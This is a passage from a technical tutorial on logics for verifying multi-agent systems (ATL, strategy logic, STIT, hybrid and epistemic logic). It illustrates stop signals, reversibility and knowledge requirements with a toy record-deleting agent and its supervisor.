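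The group in the brackets also matters, because everyone outside it counts as an opponent. If the model includes a network that could lose every stop signal, the formula fails. We can then add the network to the group, which assumes that it cooperates, or add a fairness assumption that it does not lose signals forever. Either way, the halting guarantee depends on the assumption about the network. Alur and colleagues use a fairness assumption for a train that requests entry to a crossing. The train cannot ensure that it gets in if the controller may always refuse, but it can if the controller must grant some request whenever the train makes infinitely many.

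A strategy may also exist but be too complicated for any human operator to carry out. Natural ATL limits how complicated a strategy may be. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) presents a verification tool for this logic. A strategy is an ordered list of rules, such as "if the agent is running, press stop; otherwise do nothing", and its complexity is the total size of the rules' conditions. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤k requires C to have a strategy of complexity at most k. The stop strategy above has complexity 2, while a strategy in the paper for buying coffee from a vending machine has complexity 13. For an emergency stop, it is sensible to require a small k.

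### When a player cannot see the state

The definition of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ lets a strategy depend on the full history of states, including facts the player has no way of observing. To see why this matters, suppose an alarm sounds whenever the agent attempts a deletion at s2. We split s4 in two. Waiting at s2 still leads to s4, while an attempt leads to a new state s6, labelled ref and alarm, from which the agent returns to s0. We then ask whether the agent can delete immediately whenever it has approval, without ever setting off the alarm:

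⟨⟨agent⟩⟩(G((req ∧ ok) → X del) ∧ G ¬alarm)

By the definition above, the agent at s0 can ensure that the alarm never sounds and that, whenever there is an approved request, the record is deleted at the next step. The strategy is to attempt the deletion at s1 and wait at s2. But the agent cannot follow this strategy, because it cannot tell the histories s0 s1 and s0 s2 apart.

The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies, which pick the same move after any two histories that the player cannot tell apart. If the agent attempts the deletion after both histories, the alarm sounds on s0 s2 s6. If it waits after both, it fails to delete immediately on s0 s1 s3. No uniform strategy works, so the formula is now false. It becomes true again if we let the agent see the supervisor's decision.

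Jamroga tells a similar story, due to Pierre-Yves Schobbens, about a robber facing a vault whose code is one of two digits, where the wrong digit sets off an alarm. Without the restriction to uniform strategies, the robber counts as able to open the vault, since one of the digits is right. Putting "the robber knows that" in front of the formula doesn't help. When he enters the bank he knows which state he is in, so he also "knows" that a suitable strategy exists, even though he has no such strategy that he can carry out.

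Even a uniform strategy may succeed only by luck. At s1, the strategy "attempt the deletion" is uniform and leads to a deletion at the next step, but the agent cannot know this, because the same strategy fails at s2. Objective ability requires the strategy to work from the actual state, while subjective ability requires it to work from every state that the player considers possible. At s1 the agent therefore has the objective but not the subjective ability to delete immediately. A halting requirement needs subjective ability, because an operator facing two unlabelled switches, only one of which stops the agent, has the objective ability to stop it at the first try but does not know which switch to use.

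Players can often gain the missing ability by first gathering information. Jamroga mentions a doctor who cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has. The doctor cannot be sure of choosing the right treatment immediately, but can order a blood test first. The records agent can get the information it lacks by waiting. If we replace X del with F del in the formula above, so that the deletion may come later, the agent can satisfy the formula by waiting after every request, and its ignorance delays it by one step.

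Alur and colleagues require formulas about players with incomplete information to use only goals that those players can observe. This would exclude the alarm formula, because it mentions ok. The semantics Jamroga describes has no such restriction. Verification becomes much harder in either setting, and no algorithm can decide every case for groups of players with incomplete information and perfect recall.

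### One strategy, several consequences

Each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ lets the agents in C choose new strategies. The formula ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩G(¬del ∧ ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩F del) can therefore be true at s0. It means that the supervisor can ensure that the record is never deleted while always remaining able to have it deleted. The supervisor does this by refusing every request, though it could change its policy at any time. If strategies were binding, as in a variant of ATL with irrevocable strategies, the formula would be contradictory.

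It also means that we cannot state in ATL* that one and the same strategy has two different properties. Strategy logic can do this, because it has variables for strategies. In a common notation, ∃x means "there is a strategy x", and (a, x) means "a follows x". The formula ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩G ¬del becomes ∃x ∀y (supervisor, x)(agent, y) G ¬del. A formula without an equivalent in ATL* is:

∃x (∃y (supervisor, x)(agent, y) F(req ∧ X del) ∧ ∃z (supervisor, x)(agent, z) G(req → X ¬del))

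"The supervisor has a strategy under which the agent can behave so that at some point a deletion comes directly after a request, and can also behave so that this never happens." This is true of the records agent because the supervisor can approve everything and the agent can then attempt or wait. Strategy logic can also express that a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would do better by changing only their own strategy. Jamroga reports that satisfiability is undecidable for the full logic, though a decidable fragment is still more expressive than ATL*.

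Other extensions let formulas express what players know or which state they are in. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) makes the strategies in use part of the state, so a formula can refer to what an agent would know if it took them into account. In one example, an attacker on a payment gateway can rule out some credit card numbers only by reasoning about the merchant's strategy. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) adds names for particular states to ATL.

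### Who saw to it?

ATL and strategy logic describe what players could do, but after an incident people want to know who brought it about. The logic of "seeing to it that" (STIT), which the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed in the late 1980s, has a formula stit_a φ for "agent a sees to it that φ". Its models are trees of moments. At each moment, an agent's available choices divide the paths through that moment into separate sets, and the agent's choice limits the future to one of these sets. Agents choose independently, so any combination of their choices leaves at least one path open.

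In Belnap and Perloff's original version, as Jamroga presents it, stit_a φ is true if a made an earlier choice that meets two conditions:

- φ is true on every path consistent with that choice.
- When a made the choice, φ was not yet settled, because φ was false on some other path that was still open.

In the history s0 s1 s5 s0, the agent deleted a record without waiting to hear of the approval. The supervisor saw to it that a record was deleted within three steps, because approving the request at s0 guaranteed the deletion and refusing would have prevented it. The agent did not see to this, because both of its moves at s1 led to a deletion within the three steps. The agent did see to it that the deletion came within two steps, because it could have waited, and the supervisor's approval did not settle whether it would. The supervisor is therefore responsible for the deletion, and the agent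 for how early it came.

The second condition distinguishes seeing to it that something happens from ability in ATL, where any group can trivially "ensure" something inevitable. Most versions of STIT logic include the principle that nobody sees to it that an inevitable thing happens. STIT logic is also expressive enough to embed ATL*, but this expressiveness makes reasoning in it intractable and usually undecidable.

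The two conditions leave out what the agent knows, which limits how far they capture responsibility. In the original model without the alarm, an agent that attempts a deletion at s1 sees to it that the record is deleted at the next step. An agent that makes the same attempt at s2, with the same information, does not see to anything, because a refusal follows whatever it does.

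## What do names for states make expressible?

The CTL formula AG EF idle requires that an idle state can always be reached, but any idle state will do. If an agent deletes the only copy of a record and then waits for its next request, it is idle again, so the deletion alone does not violate the formula. People who want an agent's actions to be reversible usually want a stricter guarantee that the system can return to the exact state it was in before the agent acted.

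To require this, a formula has to refer back to a particular state after time has moved on. The temporal operators covered so far move evaluation forward without recording where it began. This limitation motivated *Branching-time logics repeatedly referring to states* and other work on hybrid logic, which adds names for states.

### Nominals, @ and ↓

A nominal is an atom that is true at exactly one state of the model, so it names that state. The operator @ moves the evaluation to a named state, and the binder ↓ gives the current state a temporary name. Their truth conditions are:

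- A nominal i is true at a state q if i names q.
- @i φ ("at the state named i, φ") is true at q if φ is true at the state that i names.
- ↓x.φ ("call this state x; then φ") is true at q if φ is true at q when x names q.

Inside φ, the temporary name x works like a nominal, so @x moves the evaluation back to the state where ↓ introduced it.

In the records agent, let i name s0 and j name s5. The formula @j EX i, "at the state named j, some next state is the one named i", is true because s5 leads to s0. It is true at every state, since @j always moves evaluation to s5. The formula @i j means that i and j name the same state, so it is false here. With names for all six states, we could describe the whole graph by listing which formulas of the form @j EX i are true.

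The formula ↓x.AX ¬x ("call this state x; no next state is x") is true at every state of the agent because no state leads directly to itself. It becomes false at s4 if we add the transition s4→s4, which lets the agent stay there. To require that the agent can always move to a different state, we can write AG ↓x.EX ¬x ("at every reachable state, call it x, some next state is different from x").

Names came from the same project as tense logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hybrid Logic*, Prior wanted to translate statements about instants, ordered by "earlier" and "later", into statements with tense operators. In the late 1960s he treated a variable for an instant as a proposition that is true only at that instant, such as "it is five o'clock on 15 November 2021". He also had an operator that works like @ and a quantifier over all instants, which together made his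 tense logic as expressive as the first-order logic of earlier and later. Some philosophers find the quantifier suspect because it seems to bring back the instants he was trying to eliminate. Solomon Passy and Tinko Tinchev reinvented names in Bulgaria in the 1980s, and Valentin Goranko introduced an early version of ↓ in 1994. *Finishing Oltean's Completeness Proof in Lean 4 for Hybrid Logic L(∀)* (Ericson, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that every valid formula of the logic with Prior's quantifier can be derived from a given set of axioms and rules.

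The binder ↓ is weaker than that quantifier because it can name only the current state of evaluation. A formula with ↓ and one-step operators can therefore describe only states reachable by transitions from states it has already named.

### When two models are bisimilar

To show that names add something, we need two models that the earlier logics cannot tell apart. A bisimulation between two models is a relation ~ between their states that meets three conditions whenever q ~ q′:

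- The same atoms are true at q and q′.
- For every transition q→r there is a transition q′→r′ with r ~ r′.
- For every transition q′→r′ there is a transition q→r with r ~ r′.

Two models are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their initial states.

Every CTL* formula has the same truth value at q and q′. Given a path from q, the second condition lets us build a path from q′ one step at a time, keeping the two states at each step related. The two paths have the same trace, so formulas built from atoms with X and U have the same truth value on both. If some path from q makes Eγ true at q, the matching path makes it true at q′, and the third condition gives the converse. By induction, the same holds for formulas with nested path quantifiers.

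No formula of the modal mu-calculus distinguishes q from q′ either. The computation of a smallest set starts from the empty set, which contains neither q nor q′, and proceeds in rounds. Each round uses only atoms, the ordinary connectives and EX, so if two states are related, the resulting set still contains both or neither. The same is true of a largest set, whose computation starts from the set of all states.

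The tree of all histories of the records agent is bisimilar to its six-state graph, because we can relate each history to its last state. Kernberger and Lange (2018) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Hybrid Branching-Time Logics* that CTL* and the mu-calculus therefore can't distinguish a graph from the tree it unfolds into. This is welcome for most specifications, because the result then depends on how the agent behaves and not on how somebody drew the graph.

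### Two copies of the records agent

In the original graph, the agent goes from s5 back to s0 after a deletion, as if someone had restored the record from a backup. Suppose there is no backup. We add copies of all six states, t0 to t5, with the same labels and the same transitions among them, so t5 leads to t0. We then replace s5→s0 with s5→t0. The state t0 stands for "idle, but the record is lost", and no transition leads from the copies back to the original states.

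The two-copy model is bisimilar to the original. We relate both s0 and t0 to the original s0, both s1 and t1 to the original s1, and so on. Related states have the same labels, and the only transition that needs checking is s5→t0. It is matched by s5→s0 in the original, because t0 is related to s0. Therefore, no formula of LTL, CTL, CTL* or the mu-calculus distinguishes the agent with a backup from the one without.

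A formula with ↓ can. The table gives the truth values at s0.

| Formula | Read out | Original | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG EF idle | From every reachable state, the agent can reach an idle state | true | true |
| ↓x.AG EF x | Call this state x; from every reachable state, the agent can reach x | true | false |

In the original model, every state has a path back to s0. In the two-copy model, the history s0 s1 s5 t0 leads to a state from which the agent can never reach s0 again.

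The models no longer match once we remember the starting state. After the deletion, the original agent is back at the state named x, while the agent in the two-copy model is at a different state with the same label. For formulas with k temporary names, Kernberger and Lange therefore use a stricter kind of bisimulation. It matches the current state together with k remembered ones, and requires that any two of these states be identical in one model exactly when their counterparts are identical in the other. *A modular bisimulation characterisation for fragments of hybrid logic* (2023) proves a theorem that gives the right kind of bisimulation for each standard combination of nominals, @ and ↓.

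One might object that the example only shows a poor choice of atoms. We can add an atom present, "the record is present", which is true at s0 to s4 and false at s5 and all the copies. The CTL formula AG EF(idle ∧ present), "from every reachable state, the agent can reach an idle state with the record present", is true in the original model and false in the two-copy model, so the models are no longer bisimilar and we don't need hybrid logic to tell them apart.

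This objection is correct, and if we know what has to be restorable, an atom for it is usually the better choice. The formula ↓x.AG EF x requires that the whole state can always be restored. If the states also record how many requests the agent has handled, the formula fails even for an agent that does no damage, since the count never goes down. The advantage of ↓ is that nobody has to list in advance what must be restorable, and it covers side effects that nobody thought to label, provided the model represents them as different states. If the modeler had used the six-state graph for the agent without a backup, ↓x.AG EF x would have been true but misleading.

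The binder is also useful when a requirement applies to every state. The formula AG ↓x.AX EF x means that at every reachable state, call it x, the agent can get back to x whatever the next step is. In other words, the agent can undo every step. With nominals alone, this takes a separate clause for each state of the model.

A compromise between restoring everything and restoring one fixed condition is to require that the agent can always return to a state that agrees with the current one on a chosen list of atoms. We can express this by comparing two states atom by atom, as Weber (2007) shows in *Hybrid Branching-Time Logics*, with formulas such as p ↔ @x p, which means "p has the same truth value here as at x". CTL can express the requirement too, but it needs a clause for each combination of truth values, and ten atoms have 1,024 combinations.

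A formula containing ↓ can be true in one model and false in a bisimilar one. In the tree of histories, ↓x.AG EF x is false at the root, because each history occurs only once and nothing leads back to it. Verification tools often shrink a model by merging bisimilar states, which would turn the two-copy model into the original and make a formula that was false in the two-copy model true.

### Names for points on a line

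On a single path, a temporary name can stand for a point in time. With past and future operators, ↓ is then enough to define "until". The following adapts a definition by Franceschet, de Rijke and Schlingloff, in *Hybrid Logics on Linear Structures*, to operators that include the present moment:

φ U ψ = ↓x.F(ψ ∧ ↓y.H((Ox ∧ ¬y) → φ))

φ U ψ can be expressed by naming the current point x and stating that eventually there is a point y where ψ is true, with φ true at every point from x up to but not including y. The condition Ox ("at some point up to now, x") picks out the points that are not before x, and ¬y excludes y. For ¬del U told on a path that begins s0 s1 s3 s5, x is point 0 and y is point 2.

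Franceschet and his coauthors prove that, on linear time, ↓ with past and future operators can express exactly what first-order logic can. The main step is to translate "there is a point x such that α". Let "somewhere φ" abbreviate Oφ ∨ Fφ, which means that φ is true at some past, present or future point. The translation is ↓y.somewhere ↓x.somewhere(y ∧ α). It names the current point y, moves to some point, names it x, and returns to y to evaluate α.

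By Kamp's theorem, LTL with past operators can already express everything that first-order logic can over linear time, so names for states make formulas shorter there but don't let us express new requirements. For example, even with names we can't express Wolper's requirement that an agent check for a stop signal at every second step. Adding ↓, the operator that names the current state, also makes satisfiability non-elementary.

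Over linear time, the binder adds no expressive power without past operators or @. Evaluation can only move forward from the point x names, so x is true at that point and false at every later one. We can therefore replace each occurrence of x with "true" or "false".

These names belong to points, which occur once. A name for a state of a graph can be ambiguous, because a path through the graph may visit that state more than once. Suppose i names s0 and a path begins s0 s1 s3 s5 s0 s2. The nominal i is true at points 0 and 4, so it is unclear which point @i refers to. Franceschet and colleagues read @i φ as "φ is true at some point on the path where the state is i". On this path, @i X ok ("at i, an approval exists at the next step") is then true because of point 0, and @i X ¬ok is true because of point 4. In ordinary hybrid logic, by contrast, exactly one of @i φ and @i ¬φ is true.

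Kernberger and Lange avoid this ambiguity for temporary names. When ↓x is evaluated along a path, their semantics stores both the current state and its position on the path. The atom x is true whenever the path visits that state again, but @x returns to the stored position. The difference matters to an auditor because "the configuration before the update" may name a state that the agent enters many times, whereas "the log entry at 14:03" names a single point.

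A nominal can be useful even when it is true at more than one point on a path. The formula A XF i means "on every path, the agent is at the state named i again at some later point". It holds at s0 in the original model and fails in the two-copy model, but if we replace i with the atom idle, it holds in both. Franceschet and colleagues give another example for a system's initial state, which in our notation is E X(¬i U (i ∧ XG ¬i)), "on some path, the agent returns to i exactly once". In the two-copy model, an agent whose first request is refused and whose second is approved follows such a path. The original model has no such path, because the agent always returns to i again.

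### What hybrid CTL can and cannot express

Hybrid CTL, which adds names for states to CTL, cannot express everything that CTL* can. *On the Hybrid Extension of CTL and CTL+* (Kara, Weber and colleagues, 2009) proves that no formula of hybrid CTL is equivalent to the CTL* formula EGF p, which means that p is true infinitely often on some path.

Their proof uses a game on two trees. In the first tree, some path meets p infinitely often. In the second, every path meets p only finitely often, though the number of times can be very large. One can think of the trees as describing two agents, one that can go on deleting records forever and one that can make only a large but finite number of deletions. A player called the spoiler tries to expose a difference within a fixed number of rounds by choosing nodes and paths, and the duplicator answers in the other tree. If the spoiler chooses a path with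 infinitely many p's, the duplicator answers with one on which p is true only at the start. The spoiler must then pick a single node on the duplicator's path, and the first tree has a stretch without p long enough to contain a matching node. For any number of rounds, Kara and colleagues can construct two trees on which the duplicator survives, so no formula separates all such pairs.

The result concerns trees, where no node occurs twice on a path. Model checkers usually work on finite graphs, and there it no longer holds. Kernberger and Lange show that on finite models EGF p is equivalent to the following formula of hybrid CTL:

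EF ↓x.EF(p ∧ EX EF x)

A name for a state lets us say that the agent can reach a state x from which it can reach a state where p is true and then, at least one step later, return to x. An infinite path through a finite graph must visit some state infinitely often, so if p is true infinitely often along the path, the agent can go around a loop that contains a state where p is true. For the records agent, s0 and s5 lie on such a loop for del.

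Hybrid CTL cannot express everything in CTL*, even on finite models. Kernberger and Lange prove that it cannot express AF(p ∧ Xp), "on every path, p is eventually true at two points in a row", on these models. It can express this property on trees, because every node except the root has exactly one predecessor and a formula can refer back to it. Neither finite models nor trees are uniformly easier for hybrid CTL, so a claim about what it can express is incomplete without the kind of model the claim covers.

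Weber uses the same property of trees to define past operators. If root names the root of the tree, Yφ ("at the previous step, φ") becomes ↓x.@root EF(φ ∧ EX x), "call this node x; from the root, one can reach a node where φ is true and from which x is one step away". On a graph, the formula means only that φ could have been true one step earlier. For example, let root name s0, let φ be del, and evaluate the formula at s0. It is true because s5, where del is true, leads to s0, even if the agent has just arrived from s4 after a refusal.

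CTL* with names is stronger still, and its strength depends on where a formula may contain ↓. If ↓ may occur inside a path formula, we can write EG ↓x.XG ¬x, "on some path, no state ever occurs twice". Only infinite models satisfy this formula, so a specification in this logic can be consistent even though no finite-state agent can meet it. The mu-calculus with names cannot express this formula, but it can express that p is reachable in an even number of steps, which the strongest of Kernberger and Lange's three versions of hybrid CTL* cannot express.

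### Naming states in games

We need names in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to require that a particular player can restore a state. Galimullin and colleagues introduced Hybrid ATL, which adds nominals and @ but not ↓. Every state in their models has a name, so we can still express a requirement about all states by writing one clause per name.

Suppose the two-copy model is a game between the supervisor and the agent, as before, and i names s0. The formula ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩G ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩F i means that the supervisor can ensure that it always remains able to bring the system back to i. This is true at s0 because the supervisor can refuse every request. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G EF i means that the agent can ensure that i always stays reachable. This is false at s0 because, once the supervisor approves a request, both of the agent's moves lead to the loss of the record.

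Galimullin and colleagues then extend Hybrid ATL to a logic for changing the model, which they call LAMB, for "Logic for ATL Model Building". In LAMB, [π]φ means "after the update π, φ". There are three basic updates:

- Set an atom at a named state to true or false.
- Redirect the transition for one combination of the players' moves from a named state to another named state.
- Add a new state with a given name.

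In the two-copy model, installing a backup amounts to redirecting s5 to s0. If j names s5, we can write [j→i] AG EF i, "if s5 led to s0, then the agent could reach s0 from every reachable state". This is true at s0, although AG EF i by itself is false there. (LAMB also marks the arrow with a combination of moves and needs one update for each combination available at s5.)

The updates can also represent rules that penalize an action without making it impossible. To fine the records agent for deleting a record before it hears of the approval, we add a state named k, make del and a new atom fine true there, redirect a deletion attempt made at s1 to k, and let k lead to s0. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬fine, "the agent can ensure that it is never fined", is true in the updated model because the agent can wait after every request. A stricter rule would redirect the attempt back to s1, so that it has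 no effect.

Updates that only change atoms can make Hybrid ATL formulas exponentially shorter but add no expressive power, while updates that redirect transitions do add it. Suppose that in one game two players leave the current state exactly if their moves match, and in another they leave exactly if their moves differ. Neither player alone can force staying or leaving in either game, and no Hybrid ATL formula distinguishes the games. Now suppose an update makes the players stay when both choose move a. In the first game, player 1 can then ensure staying by choosing a. In the second, the players already stayed when both chose a, so player 1 still can't ensure staying.

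Galimullin and colleagues also propose searching for a short series of updates that makes a failed requirement true. The search needs limits on what it can change. If the requirement is that an alarm never sounds, the shortest repair may be to set the atom alarm to false at the state where it sounds, which in the real system would mean disconnecting the alarm.

### Names for cars

*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) uses nominals that can name different cells at different times, whereas in all the logics above a nominal always names the same state. The logic describes highway driving on a grid of cells, and the nominals SV ("subject vehicle") and POV (another vehicle) name the cells that two cars occupy at the current step. The operators Front, Back, Left and Right move the evaluation to a neighboring cell, and X and U move it through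 time. The operator ↓v gives the current cell the name v, which continues to refer to that cell as the cars move.

The formula G @SV ¬POV expresses the absence of a collision. It means "always, the other car is not in our car's cell". With ↓ we can also compare positions at different times. For example, @SV ↓v X @SV v means "call our car's cell v; at the next step, our car is at v", which is true when our car stays in the same cell for one step.

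The order of the operators matters because a name can refer to different cells at different times. If the atom h marks a road hazard, @SV F h means that there will eventually be a hazard in the cell where our car is now. F @SV h means that our car will eventually be in a cell with a hazard. An engineer who confuses the two could reject a car that leaves its cell before a hazard appears there, or accept one that drives into a hazard further down the road.

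The collision formula also misses the case where two cars in adjacent cells swap places between one step and the next. They must have driven through each other, but the formula is still true because they are never in the same cell at the same step. To rule this out, we can add G ¬(@SV ↓v @POV ↓w X(@SV w ∧ @POV v)), which means "it never happens that our car is at v and the other at w, and at the next step our car is at w and the other at v". The gap is harmless on a highway where all cars drive forward, but it would be serious with oncoming traffic.

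Names also reduce the number of situations that a program has to consider. On a grid of five rows and three columns, a nominal can be in 15 places, whereas an ordinary atom can be true in any of 32,768 sets of cells. If a car can only stay put or move forward one cell, its nominal has at most two possible places at the next step. The fastest of the three algorithms that Tulcan and colleagues tested uses such restrictions. It did well on a scenario in which a car joins a platoon, but gained nothing on one in which an ordinary atom marks the hazards. The algorithms are meant for generating test cases and search for traces that satisfy a formula. A successful search therefore produces an example of safe driving on the grid, but doesn't show whether a given car's software would drive that way.

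## What does it mean for an agent to know something at a point in its history?

The formula G(del → Y ok) means that whenever the agent deletes a record, an unused approval existed at the previous step. The records agent satisfies this formula even when it deletes a record without having heard from the supervisor. An approval happened to exist, but the agent had no information that ruled out a refusal. To require such information, we need the epistemic operator K_a, "agent a knows".

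### Truth in every history the agent cannot rule out

K_a φ is true at a point on a path if φ is true at every point, on any path, whose history agent a cannot distinguish from the actual one. Suppose for now that the agent remembers everything it has observed and counts the steps. Two histories are then indistinguishable if they have the same length and look the same to the agent at every step.

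After the history s0 s1, ok is true but K_a ok is false, because the agent cannot distinguish this history from s0 s2, where no approval exists. K_a F(del ∨ ref), "the agent knows that eventually it deletes the record or receives a refusal", is true, because every path that continues either history includes a deletion or a refusal. A single trace is not enough to evaluate a K_a formula, because its truth depends on all the histories the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Hyperproperties, which are requirements on sets of traces, also cannot in general be evaluated on a single trace.

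The definition belongs to the framework of interpreted systems, which Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi presented in the 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*. In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi give every agent a local state at each step and put everything else, such as messages in transit, into the environment's state. An agent cannot distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both. The records agent's local state is the sequence of its observations so far, and ok is part of the environment's state.

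K_a describes the information an agent has, whether or not the agent reasons. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) applies it to the switch of a bedside lamp. The switch "knows" that the lamp is dark when it is in the off position, but if the bulb can burn out, the switch does not know in the on position that the lamp is lit. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on the whole system. If we remove the transition s0→s2, so that the supervisor approves every request, the records agent knows at s1 that an approval exists, even though it observes the same things as before.

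Indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, so K_a obeys the principles that logicians call S5:

- K_a φ → φ: whatever the agent knows is true.
- (K_a φ ∧ K_a(φ → ψ)) → K_a ψ: if the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ.
- K_a φ → K_a K_a φ: if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.
- ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ: if the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ.
- If φ is valid, meaning true at every point of every model, then so is K_a φ.

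The principle that whatever an agent knows is true separates knowledge from belief. The principle that an agent knows what it does not know is useful to a designer, because an agent that does not know it has approval can, in principle, detect this and wait. Together, the principles also make the agent "logically omniscient", meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real program works out all of these consequences.

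### Acting on a permission the agent knows it has

We can now require that the agent deletes only with a permission it knows about:

G(X del → K_a ok)

The requirement "Always, if the agent deletes the record at the next step, it knows now that an approval exists" fails on s0 s1 s5, because at point 1 the agent is about to delete the record and K_a ok is false. In the careful variant, the agent deletes only from s3, where it observes told. The requirement holds there because ok is true after every history that ends with this observation. G(del → Y ok) holds for both agents, so it does not distinguish an agent that knows it has permission from one that has permission without knowing it.

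The formula G(del → Y told) also distinguishes the two agents. It means that whenever the agent deletes a record, an approval had reached the agent at the previous step. However, it requires the agent to learn from that message, while K_a ok allows any source of information. If the supervisor approves every request, an agent that deletes from s1 violates the formula with told but satisfies the one with K_a.

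In many systems, a requirement about facts already implies one about knowledge. Moses proves that if an agent's local state determines whether it performs an action, and φ must be true whenever it does, then the agent must know φ whenever it acts. If it acted without knowing φ, there would be another point where its local state was the same but φ was false. It would act there too, violating the requirement. For example, suppose a cash machine may pay only customers with good credit. If it loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn away a customer whose credit is good because it can't know this, even though the bank's rule is only about credit.

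The theorem does not cover the original records agent, because whether a deletion happens depends on the gate as well as the agent's local state. Letting an attempt through is the gate's action, and the gate must know that an approval exists. Without the gate, the agent could delete a record after a refusal. The theorem does apply to the careful agent, because that agent deletes a record exactly one step after it sees told.

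*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets a related standard for agents built on language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a certain name, and the search returns two. The agent's evidence is the set of states that could have produced what it observed, and this evidence refutes the assumption that only one reservation fits. The agent may cancel once it has seen that only one reservation fits or the user has said which one is meant. It may also cancel if it discloses its doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. This last condition is weaker than a requirement with K_a because it lets the agent act without knowing which reservation the user means.

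### What a group knows

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several ways in which a group Γ of agents can know something:

- **Distributed knowledge**, D_Γ φ: φ is true at every point that none of the members can distinguish from the actual one. Somebody who had all the members' information would know φ.
- **Everyone knows** φ: K_a φ is true for each member a.
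- **Common knowledge**, C_Γ φ: everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end.

Raimondi's *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification* describes a father who secretly sees his daughter smoking. Both know that she smokes, but this is not common knowledge because she does not know that he knows.

Suppose the supervisor of the records agent observes only ok. After s0 s1, the supervisor knows that an approval exists but the agent does not know this, so the two have distributed knowledge of ok. After s0 s1 s3, the agent has seen told, and the supervisor has seen the approval remain unused for another step. Each can now work out the exact history, so ok is common knowledge. This depends on the message always arriving after exactly one step if the agent waits.

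If messages can get lost, communication cannot produce common knowledge. In the standard example, two generals win only if they attack together, and they communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless a message gets through. Suppose some protocol led them to attack after k + 1 messages had arrived. The sender of the last message does not know whether it arrived, and attacks anyway. Since the generals attack only together, the other must attack even if that message is lost, so k messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument shows that they would attack with no messages at all, which contradicts the assumption. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that, if any message may fail to arrive, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

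Moses shows that agents who must act simultaneously need common knowledge of every condition that must hold when they act. For example, two agents might be required to delete two copies of a record at the same step, but only after one of them has received a request. If they communicate over an unreliable network, they may be able to comply only by never deleting anything. If they must instead delete the copies in a fixed order, the second agent needs to know only that the first knew of the request.

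### What the agent remembers

So far, we have assumed that the agent has perfect recall. Other assumptions about memory change which histories the agent can distinguish, and so what it knows. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) defines the kinds of memory in the table below. The right-hand column applies each kind to K_a Y told ("the agent knows that an approval had reached it at the previous step") when the agent arrives at s5 from s3.

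| Memory | Histories are indistinguishable if they have | Is K_a Y told true at s5? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | the same observation at every step | yes, always |
| Clock only | the same length and the same last observation | yes at step 3, no at step 6 |
| None | the same last observation | no, never |

With perfect recall, the agent remembers having seen told. With no memory, it sees only del, which it would also see after s0 s1 s5. An agent with only a clock can use the step number. At step 3, the only history that ends at s5 is s0 s1 s3 s5, so the agent knows that an approval had arrived. At step 6, it could have had either of these histories:

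- s0 s1 s5 s0 s1 s3 s5, where the approval reached it just before the second deletion
- s0 s1 s3 s5 s0 s1 s5, where it did not

From step 9 on, both routes to s5 are always possible, so the clock never again tells the agent which one it took.

An agent may also have perfect recall without a clock. Such an agent remembers the order of its observations but does not notice a step that changes nothing it can see. For the records agent, the lack of a clock makes no difference, since every transition changes what it sees. An agent that remembers only the last few states needs no separate definition, because a modeler can include its memory in the states and then treat it as an agent without memory.

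With a clock, perfect recall corresponds to an axiom that links knowledge and time:

K_a Xφ → X K_a φ

The agent with only a clock violates the principle that if an agent knows φ will be true at the next step, then at the next step it knows φ. The violation occurs at step 5 of the history s0 s1 s5 s0 s1 s3 s5. The agent sees that told is true, so it knows that Y told will be true at the next step. At that step, Y told is true, but the agent does not know it.

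### No learning and the 96 logics

The converse axiom, X K_a φ → K_a Xφ, means "if the agent will know φ at the next step, it already knows that φ will be true then". In systems with a clock, it characterizes an agent that does not learn. If such an agent cannot distinguish two runs now, it never will. The records agent does learn. At point 1 on s0 s1 s3, it will know told at the next step, but it does not yet know that told will be true, because a refusal is still possible.

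If all runs start in the same state and there is a clock, an agent that does not learn can never tell any two runs apart. At each step, it knows only what is true on every run at that step. Without a clock, it can still notice some changes. For example, it may see a light turn from white to gray, as long as this happens on every run and so doesn't reveal which run is actual.

In 1989 Halpern and Vardi classified the logics of knowledge and time by whether agents have perfect recall, whether they learn, whether they have a clock, and whether all runs start in the same state, which gives 16 combinations. Time may be linear or branching, and formulas may refer to one agent, to several, or to several and their common knowledge, so there are six possible languages for each combination and 96 logics in all.

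Some assumptions don't change which formulas are valid. Halpern and colleagues show that, if agents may both forget and learn, adding a clock or a single starting state validates no new formulas, so no axiom in these languages can express that agents have a clock. For other combinations, such as perfect recall with common knowledge among two or more agents, no algorithm can list all the valid formulas. The choice of memory assumption also affects how much computation it takes to check a model, and perfect recall usually takes more.

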